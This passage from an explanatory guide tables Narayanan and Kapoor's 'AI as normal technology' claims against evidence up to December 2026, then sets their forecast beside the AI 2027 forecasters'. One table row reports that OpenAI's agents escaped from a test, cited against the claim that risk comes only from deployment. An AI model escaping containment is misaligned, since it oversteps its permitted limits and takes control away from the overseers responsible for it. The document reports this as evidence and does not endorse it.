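Narayanan and Kapoor's claims have had mixed results:

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better models don't quickly transform the economy | Growth and unemployment looked ordinary in the spring | Supported so far |
| AI can do much of a job without eliminating it | More radiologists, and about as many translators | Supported so far |
| Test scores exaggerate usefulness at work | The top models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees | Supported |
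| AI can far outperform people at few real-world cognitive tasks | Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Strained |
| AI research is nowhere near self-improvement | Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before, and METR thinks most of the speed-up is probably due to AI | Strained |
| Risks come from deployment, not development | OpenAI's agents escaped from a test | Strained |
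| AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Results in mathematics and software don't bear on this | Untested here |
| Organisations will take decades to adapt | Too early to tell | Untested |
| Self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence | Nobody has achieved full self-improvement | Untested |

The supported claims are mostly about the economy, and the strained ones are about research and safety. According to the guide, the two halves of the thesis rest on largely separate arguments, so a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The guide adds in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

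Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns what happens after invention. But they have made one prediction that can be checked soon. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered, "pretty much like the world in 2025". Lifland and colleagues think there is about an even chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because AI could gain that ability before people have made much use of it.
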